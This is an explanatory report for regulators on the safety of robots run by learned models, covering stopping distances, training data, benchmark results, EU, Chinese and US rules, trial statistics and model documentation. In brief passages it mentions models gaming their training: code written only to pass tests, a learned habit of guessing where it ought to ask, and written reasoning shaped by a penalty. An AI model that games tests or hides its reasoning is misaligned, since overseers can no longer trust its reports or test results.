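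A robot may respond differently to the same scene because the model uses random numbers to generate its actions, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. An investigator who wants to reproduce an accident exactly will also need a record of those numbers.

### Why the control rate matters

Robots also carry out part of each sequence before they use a new image. In Physical Intelligence's tests, robots that made 50 movements a second spent half a second completing 25 movements before π0 calculated the next sequence.

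The distance a machine covers between decisions is its speed divided by the number of decisions per second. An arm moving at 1 metre per second under a planner that makes 8 decisions a second travels 12.5 centimetres between decisions, which is more than the width of most cups. Under a model that takes in a new image every half second, the same arm at the same speed would travel 50 centimetres between images.

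The arm needs still more room to stop. Suppose a person's hand enters the scene just after the camera has taken an image. The arm continues until the next image, then for as long as the model takes to process it, and then while it brakes. For speed v, decision rate f, processing delay L and braking deceleration b, the total distance is

D = v(1/f + L) + v²/(2b)

With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the arm in the example travels 12.5 + 10 + 10 = 32.5 centimetres. At half the speed it travels about 14 centimetres, less than half as far, because the braking distance depends on the square of the speed. The person's hand may also be moving towards the arm, which shortens the gap further.

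This calculation assumes that the planner is the only part of the robot that can react. A faster control model or a separate sensor may stop the arm sooner, so a regulator should ask how often each part of the system runs and what information it uses. A maker could truthfully say that its robot is controlled 1,000 times a second if the motor controller runs at that rate. But that controller may only keep the joints at their target angles, with no information about people nearby, while new camera images affect the movement twice a second.

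A model that relies on camera images alone may also fail to detect that the robot's arm is pressing on someone outside the camera's view. Physical Intelligence's robots, for example, insert keys and spread peanut butter without force sensing, according to the designer of a set of challenge tasks for humanoids quoted in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

Delays get longer when the model runs in a data centre. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the long gaps between a language model's commands to slow reasoning and limited internet speed. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says its planning model has the sub-second latency needed to operate robots safely. That is probably quick enough for deciding when to start the next step, but not for avoiding a hand, since an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 90 centimetres during a 0.9-second delay. The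 same model estimates when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A robot pouring 50 millilitres a second could then be off by about 50 millilitres.

### Where the training data comes from, and why it is scarce

To learn movements, a model needs recordings that pair what a robot sensed with what its motors did. The web has plenty of images and videos of people moving cups, but almost none come with motor commands, so someone has to produce the recordings with a robot.

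The most direct way to collect training data is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while it records the session. The roboticist in the Scientific American interview says that someone does this hundreds of times per task before the robot can do it alone. At one minute each, 300 demonstrations take five hours, not counting the time to put the cup back. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, which would take one full-time operator about five years to record. The model also learns the operators' habits. If they always worked alone at a tidy table, it has no examples of how to react when a child reaches for the cup.

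In simulation, a robot can practise thousands of times faster and break nothing, and the software can record every command and its result. This works well for some skills, such as balance, because balance depends mostly on the robot's own weight and joints, which engineers can measure. Nvidia's researchers trained HOVER entirely in simulation, and it then controlled real humanoids without further training. A wet cup or a crumpled towel is harder to simulate accurately. Camera noise, poor lighting and worn parts can also make a robot fail at something it did well in simulation.

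Developers also use ordinary video, because it shows what objects look like and the order in which people do things. But video does not include forces or joint angles, and a human hand differs from a gripper, so developers still need some robot recordings to connect images with commands.

Fleet logs are recordings that robots already in use send back to their maker. They cover real homes and factories, including situations nobody thought to stage. Zhang and colleagues expect these logs to give companies with many robots a lasting advantage over newcomers and public institutions. For a regulator, collecting them raises questions about the privacy of the people recorded. A company that collects fleet logs also probably intends to retrain its model, so the robot's behaviour may change after sale.

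World models might reduce the shortage. A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to an action, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. Specialists now build most simulated environments by hand, which is slow. A world model learns from data instead, so a developer could use it to create a thousand different simulated kitchens for a robot to practise in. A robot could also use one to compare possible actions before it moves, for example by predicting that a cup will tip over if it pulls on the rim.

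A world model can predict a scene that looks right but is physically wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a world model that underestimates how easily a car skids in rain. A vehicle trained in it may learn to drive too fast, and will pass its tests if the company runs them in the same world model. Similarly, a robot that handles cups could learn too loose a grip from a model that underestimates how slippery wet porcelain is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Their institute has received money from Nvidia and Google, and one of them, Fei-Fei Li, runs World Labs, which builds world models. These interests are a reason for caution about the benefits they predict, but their warnings deserve more weight because they go against those interests. Regulators should ask whether a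 company trained and tested its robot in the same learned simulator, and how much it tested the real machine.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the work, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robot's arms and hands.

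凤凰网 points out that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line. A 96% success rate could mean 24 successes out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000. Its meaning also depends on what counted as one attempt. If an attempt was a single bracket, and errors were independent, a container of ten brackets would be entirely correct only about 66% of the time, since 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66. If an attempt was a whole container, 96% of containers were entirely correct.

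The model did worse on other tasks. In a test similar to the cup example, it took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75% of attempts, up from 29% for the earlier model, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). It swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% of attempts, while the earlier model always failed. Results for Google's previous release, Gemini Robotics 2 in July, were just as uneven. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb and 36% for screwing one in. A regulator should therefore treat the 96% as a result for sorting brackets and ask for separate results on any other task the maker advertises.

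General language models have also become surprisingly good at controlling robots, though they weren't designed mainly for that. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several on a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

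GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in all 30 attempts at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor, but in only 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven tasks. Across all the models tested, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The objects were simulated, so the results are weak evidence about real cups or real collisions. In the task closest to "put the cup on the shelf", an attempt counted as a success if a box was resting on the correct shelf and the robot's hands were clear of it. The criterion did not cover whether the robot bumped into anything on the way.

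It is unclear whether general language models will replace dedicated robot models. In the October simulation tests that 新智元 describes, four language models beat a dedicated model at following instructions and understanding space, but all of them lost to it at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. A month later, after newer models came out, *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, which sells robot evaluations, ranked language models first and second in its index of robot benchmarks. The index combines different tests from those 新智元 covers, so the rankings do not directly conflict. Playground also found that the share of tasks the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months, although robots remained slow and most tasks on real machines remained unsolved. At this pace, a rule written around one design or one year's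 success rates could soon be out of date.

### Facts to request about any robot

A regulator can ask the same basic questions about all these designs. For an imaginary robot that puts cups on shelves, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts are learned? | "AI-powered perception and control" | The planner and the arm's control model, with their version numbers |
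| Which parts are fixed code? | "Proprietary safety software" | The joint calculations, the motor controller and a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second |
| Do the weights change after sale? | "The robot keeps improving" | Not during use; the maker sends new weights about every three months |
| Who can update it? | "Authorised partners" | The maker can change both models, and the planner's developer can change the planner on its own servers |
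| What happens if the network connection fails? | "It fails safely" | The arm stops within 0.3 seconds, keeps its grip and waits |
| What can stop the motion? | "The AI avoids people" | A laser scanner and an emergency button, neither of which depends on a learned model |

Telling a regulator that a model's weights are fixed can be accurate but misleading. In the Artificial Analysis test, the models' weights stayed the same, but each model reused notes and code it had saved during practice. A robot sold with this feature could behave differently after a week in someone's kitchen, even though its weights had not changed. A regulator should therefore also ask what the robot stores and whether the owner can inspect or reset that data.

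More people and companies may be able to update a robot than its maker expects. A company that runs the planner on its own servers can replace it without touching the robot. Customers may also be able to retrain the control model, since Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new machine in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The regulator needs to know who retests the whole robot after each kind of change.

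A lost connection matters less if the models run on the robot itself. Google DeepMind released a version that can run on board in June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Gemini Robotics*. Many robots will probably keep the fast control model on board and the planner in a data centre. If the connection fails while the arm is lifting a cup, the control model may still have an instruction to finish. The maker has to decide whether the robot completes that step, holds still or puts the cup down, and the best choice may be different for an empty cup and a pan of hot oil.

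The component that stops a robot should work even when the robot's learned models are wrong. On an arm bolted to a table, a separate circuit can cut the power and apply the brakes. A humanoid that loses power may fall, possibly onto the person it was meant to avoid, so something has to keep it upright while it stops. According to Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the model controls a robot's whole body and balances its centre of gravity. If a robot relies on such a model for balance, its emergency stop may depend on the same model whose mistake made the stop necessary. The regulator should ask the maker whether it does.

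## What proof of safety do robot rules ask for, and what can researchers supply?

A company usually has to show that a robot is safe before selling it. Engineers have done this in much the same way for decades, and most rules for robots are still based on that method. It works less well when a learned model decides how the robot moves.

### The conventional method

The engineer first lists everything about the machine that could hurt someone. An arm that puts cups on shelves could crush a hand against the shelf, hit someone in the face or spill hot tea. For each hazard, the engineer estimates how serious the injury could be and how likely it is, and then reduces the risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets the order of steps for reducing it. The maker must first try to remove the hazard by changing the design, for example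 by fitting a weaker motor. If some risk remains, the maker adds protection such as a fence or a sensor, and then warns the user about any remaining risk.

Much of this protection takes the form of safety functions, parts of the machine meant to prevent injury. One such function might stop the arm whenever a laser scanner detects someone within a metre. Engineers set a maximum failure rate for each one. Under ISO 13849-1, the standard many of them use, a common target for industrial robots is less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

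Engineers check this by calculation, not by running a robot for a million hours. They build the safety function from parts with known failure rates and calculate the failure rate of the whole. Suppose a switch that cuts the motor's power sticks once in every 10,000 uses. If the engineer fits two in series, both should stick only once in 100 million uses, as long as they fail independently. The software is usually short enough for a reviewer to read every line and test every branch.

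This calculation doesn't work for a learned model. A manufacturer can measure how quickly a switch wears out, but a neural network makes mistakes on particular inputs, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur. A person detector that misses people in dark coats may work well all summer and fail often on December evenings. Adding a second copy of the network wouldn't help, because it would miss the same people.

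It is also harder to list every hazard of a robot that takes spoken instructions than of a welding robot that does one job. The hazards depend on what people ask the robot to fetch, carry or pour.

### Stopping a humanoid

For most machines, the last resort is to cut the power, and the Machinery Regulation normally requires this once a machine has stopped. But a humanoid needs power to stay upright. If a 60-kilogram humanoid's centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 470 joules, while a 10-kilogram arm moving at 1 metre per second has 5 joules of kinetic energy. Pressing the emergency button could therefore be more dangerous than the movement it was meant to stop, even though a person underneath would not absorb all the energy of the fall.

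The regulation leaves room for a better solution, in which a humanoid could kneel or sit down before its power goes off. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger "safeguard movements". After an ordinary stop, makers may also keep the motors powered if the machine monitors that it is staying still. But kneeling takes time and makes the balance controller part of a safety function, so if that controller is a neural network, the maker again has to show that a learned model almost never fails. The regulation also says that a power failure must not create a hazard, and a sudden one leaves no time to kneel, though a reserve battery might help.

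International standards give humanoid makers only limited guidance. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, including risk assessment, safety functions and stopping. ISO 13482 covers service robots, which work in places like homes and hospitals. Perlo and colleagues say its 2025 edition emphasises reliable sensors and checking decisions with more than one kind of sensor. In 2025 an ISO group was still drafting ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Without such a standard, a humanoid maker has to combine the existing ones and make its own safety argument for whatever they don't cover.

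### What EU law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, although the original text gives 14 January. It replaces a 2006 directive in which the Commission found gaps on AI and robotics.

Under the new rules, neither a hardware fault nor an error in the control system's logic may lead to a hazardous situation. A learned controller will sometimes make errors, so its maker can probably comply only by designing the rest of the machine so that those errors do no harm. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within a "defined task and movement space", and someone must be able to correct them at all times. Their makers must ensure that software with a safety function records its safety-related decisions.

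Makers of most machines carry out their own conformity assessment. However, if a machine-learning system has self-evolving behaviour and performs a safety function, an outside "notified body" must assess that system, but not the rest of the machine. If a large model moves a robot's arm but a conventional laser scanner stops the arm, this rule does not require anyone outside the company to examine the model.

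Robot makers had also expected to comply with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents. The Parliament and the Council will have two months to object to the delegated acts, and either can extend this by another two.

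The official case for a single set of rules is that the two laws might overlap and that machinery makers need a simpler framework. It also makes sense from an engineering standpoint to assess a person detector and the robot arm together, because whether the detector's mistakes matter depends on the arm's speed and brakes, which machinery law already covers. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, notes that the amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

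The European Trade Union Confederation opposes the change. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, illustrate its case with a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker, where no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that nobody yet knows how completely its safeguards will carry over. Makers can rely on the AI Act's standards until there are machinery standards for AI, but a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not require.

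Their complaint about a gap until 2028 is weaker than it looks, because the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's own requirements for AI in products to the same date. Workers would have waited just as long if machinery had stayed under the Act. The real danger is that the Commission misses the deadline. The fear of weaker safeguards is harder to dismiss, because the Commission has not yet adopted the new text. The Machinery Regulation has some rules for machines that learn, but none on the quality of training data, which is probably where a detector that misses dark coats went wrong.

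Ståhl and Romani also worry about the definition of a safety component. Under the Omnibus, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Features meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance do not count. A maker might therefore describe learned collision avoidance as a way to prevent costly stoppages. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people, so the maker's description should not decide whether the feature counts. A researcher can test this by switching the feature off. If the robot then hits a dummy, there is good reason to treat the feature as a safety component.

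### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The requirement for an outside assessment depends on the phrase "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", which the Machinery Regulation doesn't define. It is unclear whether the phrase covers a model whose weights the maker fixes before sale.

On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only systems that change after sale. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", and the regulation also refers to a machine's "learning phase" and the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. On a broad reading, the phrase covers any system that learned its behaviour. The European Union exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, a description that fits neural networks poorly. The preamble also justifies outside assessment by citing dependence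 on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, all of which can be present in a model that no longer learns.

Intertek (2025), a certification company, favours something close to the broad reading, in which a system's capacity to adapt matters more than when it learned. It acknowledges that most models have fixed parameters once in use, so this reading would bring many more products under the rule. But Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* concludes only that these fixed models "may" be included. Certification companies sell these assessments, so they benefit from the broad reading.

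The two readings give different answers to the question of whether a robot needs an outside assessment because of self-evolving behaviour:

| System in the robot | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A laser scanner with fixed code stops the arm | No | No |
| A frozen camera model detects people and stops the arm | No | Yes |
| The same camera model also stores a map of where people usually stand | Unclear | Yes |
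| The camera model's weights change during use | Yes | Yes |
| A frozen model moves the arm, and a laser scanner stops it | No | No |

The difference matters most when a robot maker builds its own person detector. A company that sells a detector separately needs a notified body anyway, unless it fully applies suitable harmonised standards. A detector built into the robot probably falls outside that rule, so on the narrow reading its maker could assess it without a notified body.

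Researchers can't settle the legal question, but they can explain that freezing a model's weights keeps test results valid until the next update but doesn't make the model easier to inspect. A model that keeps learning is also hard to inspect, and it soon differs from the version that passed the test. A regulator could reasonably require an outside assessment of both kinds of model and regular retesting of those that keep learning.

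Researchers may still be able to influence how officials read the phrase. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) includes a sheet on the two categories concerned, which notified bodies can revise. IBF Solutions, which advises companies on machine safety, reports that the Commission planned to publish its official guide to the regulation in the last quarter of 2026 and that the chapters available so far were drafts.

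### China and the United States

China is planning mandatory standards for humanoid robots. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry ministry proposed nine on 2 December 2026. One covers ethical design, and the others include mechanical safety, electrical safety and data recording. According to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), the public consultation is on the plan to write these standards, so the details may change. The public can comment from 3 to 9 December.

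Under the ethics proposal, a humanoid would have to make clear that it is a robot the whole time it is switched on. It would have to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, and it would need a single control to turn off its emotional mode and an identification code that nobody can alter. An inspector could check most of this by operating the robot. The proposed limit on excessive emotional companionship is harder to test, because researchers would probably have to follow users for months. Evidence that a humanoid won't hit or fall on anyone presumably belongs under the mechanical-safety standard.

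Three robot makers, UBTech, Unitree and Agibot, are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know what is technically feasible, but they would benefit from requirements that their own robots already meet. Independent researchers could propose tests that those robots might fail.

Other Chinese documents leave technical questions open. The science ministry's new guidelines, described in Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), call for people to be able to suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation. A walking humanoid could meet this only if it had a safe way to stop. The industry ministry's August draft plan calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading what humanoids can do, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

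In the United States, the evidence a maker must provide depends on which sector's regulator covers the robot. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration regulates employers and does not approve workplace robots before sale. Perlo and colleagues describe a proposed vehicle programme, AV STEP, in which makers would disclose the simulations they used for training, where the vehicle is meant to operate and how people oversee it. The same information would be useful for a warehouse robot, but an adviser would first have to find an agency with the power to ask for it.

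### Gaps in the rules

In 2025, Perlo and colleagues compared the rules in the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found no adequate process for certifying robots that move freely among people, few reliable benchmarks for such robots, and no laws that require makers to use those benchmarks. They also found the rules on monitoring robots after sale vague. For example, they ask whether being able to "correct" a machine at all times means changing its actions as they happen or sending it new software, and who would do this. They found very little in the rules about job losses or people's attachment to robots. China's proposal would address attachment, but their comparison did not cover China.

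The Omnibus has changed one of their findings, the supposed conflict between the one-year and six-month record-keeping rules. The AI Act's six-month rule no longer applies directly to machinery, so for now robot makers need only follow the Machinery Regulation's one-year rule. But the Commission must reflect the AI Act's logging rules in its delegated acts, and careless drafting could bring the overlap back.

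The limits on who can see the records and what they contain are a more serious problem. Makers keep them only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. This rule gives the forklift driver in the unions' example no right to see them. The records also cover only software with a safety function. If a laser scanner stops the arm, the rule does not require any record of why the large model moved the arm towards someone. Researchers could ask the Commission to address both points in the delegated acts.

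### How many trials would show that a robot is safe?

Better benchmarks would help, but they would need to be very large. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them will be errors. Most might be harmless, such as putting a cup down slightly off-centre. But if one error in 1,000 could injure someone, such an error would occur about once every ten days.

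Suppose a robot completes n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a maker needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. If the true rate were higher, that many trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. If one failure occurs, the maker needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

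A robot can make 30,000 ordinary movements in three days. But 30,000 trials in which a dummy hand enters the arm's path, at two minutes each, would take a single test rig 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. The usual target for a safety function is less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and showing that would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Running day and night, one robot would need more than 340 years to reach that total, and 1,000 robots would need about four months.

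Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 61 out of 100 in Artificial Analysis' humanoid test is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 51% to 70%, and that range treats ten very different tasks as one. Even ten successes in ten attempts at one task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one tells nothing about the result of another. Robot trials often break this assumption. If a robot repeats a task 1,000 times in the same kitchen, the results mostly show how well it works in that kitchen. Statisticians can make a rough correction by calculating an effective number of trials:

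n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each kitchen, and ρ measures how similar the results within a kitchen are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a maker runs 1,000 trials in each of 30 kitchens, and ρ is 0.1. The 30,000 trials provide as much information as about 300 independent trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. If the maker instead runs ten trials in each of 3,000 kitchens, the bound is about 1 in 5,000. An adviser can't measure ρ from a test with no failures, so they have to estimate it from other robots or show the result for several values.

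Even a very large test applies only to the conditions and software tested. A robot that is safe around adults in a kitchen may be dangerous in a nursery, where people are smaller and closer to the floor. New weights make the robot a different system, so strictly the count of clean trials restarts at zero. A maker that releases new weights every three months could not finish the 25-week test on one rig before the next version. Researchers can argue that some of the earlier evidence still counts, for example after rerunning the trials most likely to reveal a difference, but they should present this as a judgement, not a calculated bound. Random trials also reveal little about misuse, because people can deliberately choose instructions that make a language-controlled robot cause harm.

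### What researchers can offer instead

Since tests cannot show that a learned model almost never fails, researchers can be more useful by helping to keep the robot safe when the model is wrong. The best-established way is to add an independent safety layer of fixed code and hardware that can override the model. Engineers can use conventional methods to show that this layer is reliable, and they then need less evidence that the model is. If one in 10,000 of the model's movements is dangerous and the layer misses one in 10,000 dangerous movements, only one movement in 100 million should be both dangerous and missed. But this assumes that the failures are unrelated. If the model and the layer depend on the same camera, dirt on the lens could disable both, so an adviser should check which parts they share.

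Some safety layers slow the robot instead of stopping it. One technique uses a control barrier function, h. In a simple case, h is the distance between the arm and a person, minus the smallest distance considered safe. The layer changes the model's commands whenever necessary to keep

dh/dt ≥ −αh

If α is 2 per second, the arm can approach at up to 1 metre per second when it has half a metre to spare, and at up to 0.2 metres per second when it has 10 centimetres. Its permitted speed falls to zero as it reaches the minimum distance. Engineers can prove mathematically that the arm will not come closer than that. The proof assumes that the sensors measure the distance correctly and that the arm can slow down as fast as the layer requires, so a regulator should ask for evidence of both.

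A fixed layer can prevent only hazards that someone has described in terms it can measure. Distance and speed are easy to measure, but a laser scanner can't detect that a cup contains bleach or that the robot is giving tablets to the wrong patient.

Limits on speed and force require even less information about the surroundings. An arm's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so slowing a 10-kilogram arm from 1 to 0.25 metres per second reduces its energy from 5 joules to about 0.3. A collision may then be harmless even if every sensor fails to detect the person. However, the robot takes longer to do its work, and a low speed protects people less if the robot is holding a knife or a pan of hot oil.

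Makers can also restrict where the robot works and what it does. If an arm only moves boxes behind a fence, tests can cover most of the conditions it will meet. Such restrictions fit the EU's requirement for a defined task and movement space. The defined task is much less clear for a home robot advertised as able to do any chore. A researcher can advise the regulator to ask the maker for a specific list of chores and check that the tests cover it.

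In a staged release, the maker starts with a few supervised robots and adds more as the evidence improves. The European Union now allows member states to permit real-world testing of high-risk AI in machinery, under national frameworks that they must notify to the Commission. A hundred robots making 10,000 movements a day each would produce a million movements a day in real conditions, far more than most laboratories could manage. But people near the first robots bear the risk, so staged release should supplement the other protections. The maker should also decide in advance which results would lead it to pause the release.

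For a factory arm, a fixed safety layer, speed limits and a fence can together deal with most collisions. Protecting people from a humanoid in a home is much harder, because the robot can fall, has no fence around it, and does varied tasks. Regulators will probably have to rely more on staged release and data about what goes wrong.

This only works if makers report their failures, which they may be reluctant to do, as regulators learned after a Cruise robotaxi accident in 2023. Near misses are especially useful because they happen more often than injuries. The Machinery Regulation already requires the Commission to take into account known accidents, serious "close calls" and at least four years of accident data when it considers whether a type of machine should need a stricter assessment.

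Most new humanoids do not have a four-year record. But the Commission can also require an outside assessment for a type of machine that presents a serious potential risk if harmonised standards are missing or the methods for assessing the risk of a new technology are uncertain. Researchers can provide evidence on both points before anyone has been hurt.

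## How much technical detail does a regulator need?

The developer of a large model has thousands of pages of code, training logs and test results, and a robot maker has similar records about its machine. Officials have to guess when they receive too little of this material, but they would struggle to find the facts that matter if they received all of it. A company could even hide a problem by sending too much.

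A simple rule helps an adviser choose: a regulator needs a detail if a different answer would change its decision.

### Trying the rule on five details

Suppose a robot maker has released an update, and an authority must decide whether to order a retest that costs €100,000. The authority thinks there is a 30% chance that the update changed the model that moves the arm. If it did, skipping the retest would cause €500,000 of harm on average. Without more information, the authority should order the retest, because skipping it has an expected cost of €150,000. If the maker reveals which model changed, the authority can order the retest only if the arm's model changed, which reduces the expected cost to €30,000. That information is worth €70,000. Information that wouldn't change the authority's decision to retest is worth nothing here.

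Knowing which optimiser a company used would probably not change what an inspector does. The optimiser is the procedure that sets how far training adjusts each parameter at each step, and many developers use one called Adam. The choice could still matter to the Commission, which would have a reason to lower its compute thresholds if a new optimiser let developers reach the same ability with half the compute.

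The exact amount of total training compute matters much more near a legal threshold than elsewhere. In the EU, a developer takes on extra duties when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, but models trained with 4 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP are treated the same.

The reward used in reinforcement learning usually passes the test. For example, an official who knew of a penalty like Google's would trust a model's written reasoning less.

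The useful level of detail about data sources depends on the decision. A copyright official needs to know whether a developer crawled the web or bought licences, while a robot inspector needs to know whether any movements were recorded with a child in the room. A list of ten million web addresses would not help either of them much.

Who can update a robot almost always matters, since an update can make the test results out of date.

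The rule works less well when the regulator does not yet know what it will have to decide. Nobody can tell before an accident which log entry will explain it, so companies should keep many more details than they send. Some details are useful only for checking others. For example, a regulator can use the hours of chip use to check a compute figure. Officials who have never heard of reward hacking will not see why the scoring program matters, so they need a researcher's help to apply the rule, rather than letting the company decide which of its own facts are relevant.

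### The EU's documentation form

The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the *Transparency Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, already settles many of these choices. The code's signatories commit to recording at least the information the form lists when they put a model on the EU market. They give some items to downstream providers unprompted. The AI Office must request the items meant for it, and national authorities must make their requests through the AI Office.

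| Item, with recommended length | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (20 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Training process (400 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for design choices (200 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type and origin of data (tick boxes) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data (300 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
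| How the provider cleaned and prepared data (300 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Compute needed to run the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

A request from the AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items that are "strictly necessary" for the task at the time. This limit makes it hard for the Office to collect information in case an investigator needs it later, but signatories must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

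Only the Commission, through the AI Office, enforces the duties on model providers, so it needs to distinguish 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from 1.1 × 10²⁵. A national authority examining a robot does not need that precision, and an order of magnitude gives it a rough idea of the model's scale.

Twenty words about a model's architecture are enough for a regulator. "A transformer that takes in text and images and produces text" covers most of what an official can use, because very different models share the same architecture.

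The 400-word limit on training is tighter, and the form's own example uses the space poorly. It lists the optimiser, the loss and the number of passes through the data, then describes further training on human preferences "to align the model with human values". An official would not learn from it who compared the answers or what those people could check. The example also presents the aim of training as if it were the result. A developer could honestly copy this style and never mention a penalty like Google's.

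A more useful entry might read: "Paid reviewers without medical training compared answers, including answers about medicine. A program scored code by running tests and could not detect code written only for those tests. A penalty for long answers also applied to the written reasoning." That is about 40 words, and each sentence suggests something to test. The field's instructions already call for what the model "is designed to optimise for", so an official can reasonably ask for this kind of answer.

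### What a robot maker receives

A robot maker that builds another company's model into its robots receives the model's intended uses, a description of the kinds of system the model suits, and the hardware and software it needs. By default, the robot maker does not receive a description of the training process, the reasons for design choices, the amount of data or the training compute.

Under the *Transparency Chapter*, a downstream provider can ask a signatory for more information. The signatory must supply what the provider needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to meet the provider's own legal duties, normally within 14 days. The signatory can still protect its trade secrets.

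How a regulator words its request therefore matters. A developer will probably refuse to send its whole reinforcement-learning recipe, but would find it harder to refuse to say whether training rewarded the model for finishing quickly or penalized it for stopping to ask a question. A robot maker needs to know this, because a model that learned to avoid asking may guess which bottle contains bleach instead of checking with a person.

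Some robot makers will not receive the form. Providers of free, open-source models do not have to supply this documentation unless the model has systemic risk, although a robot maker can examine an open-source model's weights itself. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### How to calculate training compute

For many language models, an adviser can estimate training compute with one line of arithmetic:

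C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training compute of 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations is 90 times the 10²³ threshold for a general-purpose model and just below the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. If reinforcement learning adds 20%, the total rises to 1.08 × 10²⁵, above the systemic-risk threshold.

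The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of theirs for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion per token, entering the full trillion would give a figure about ten times too high.

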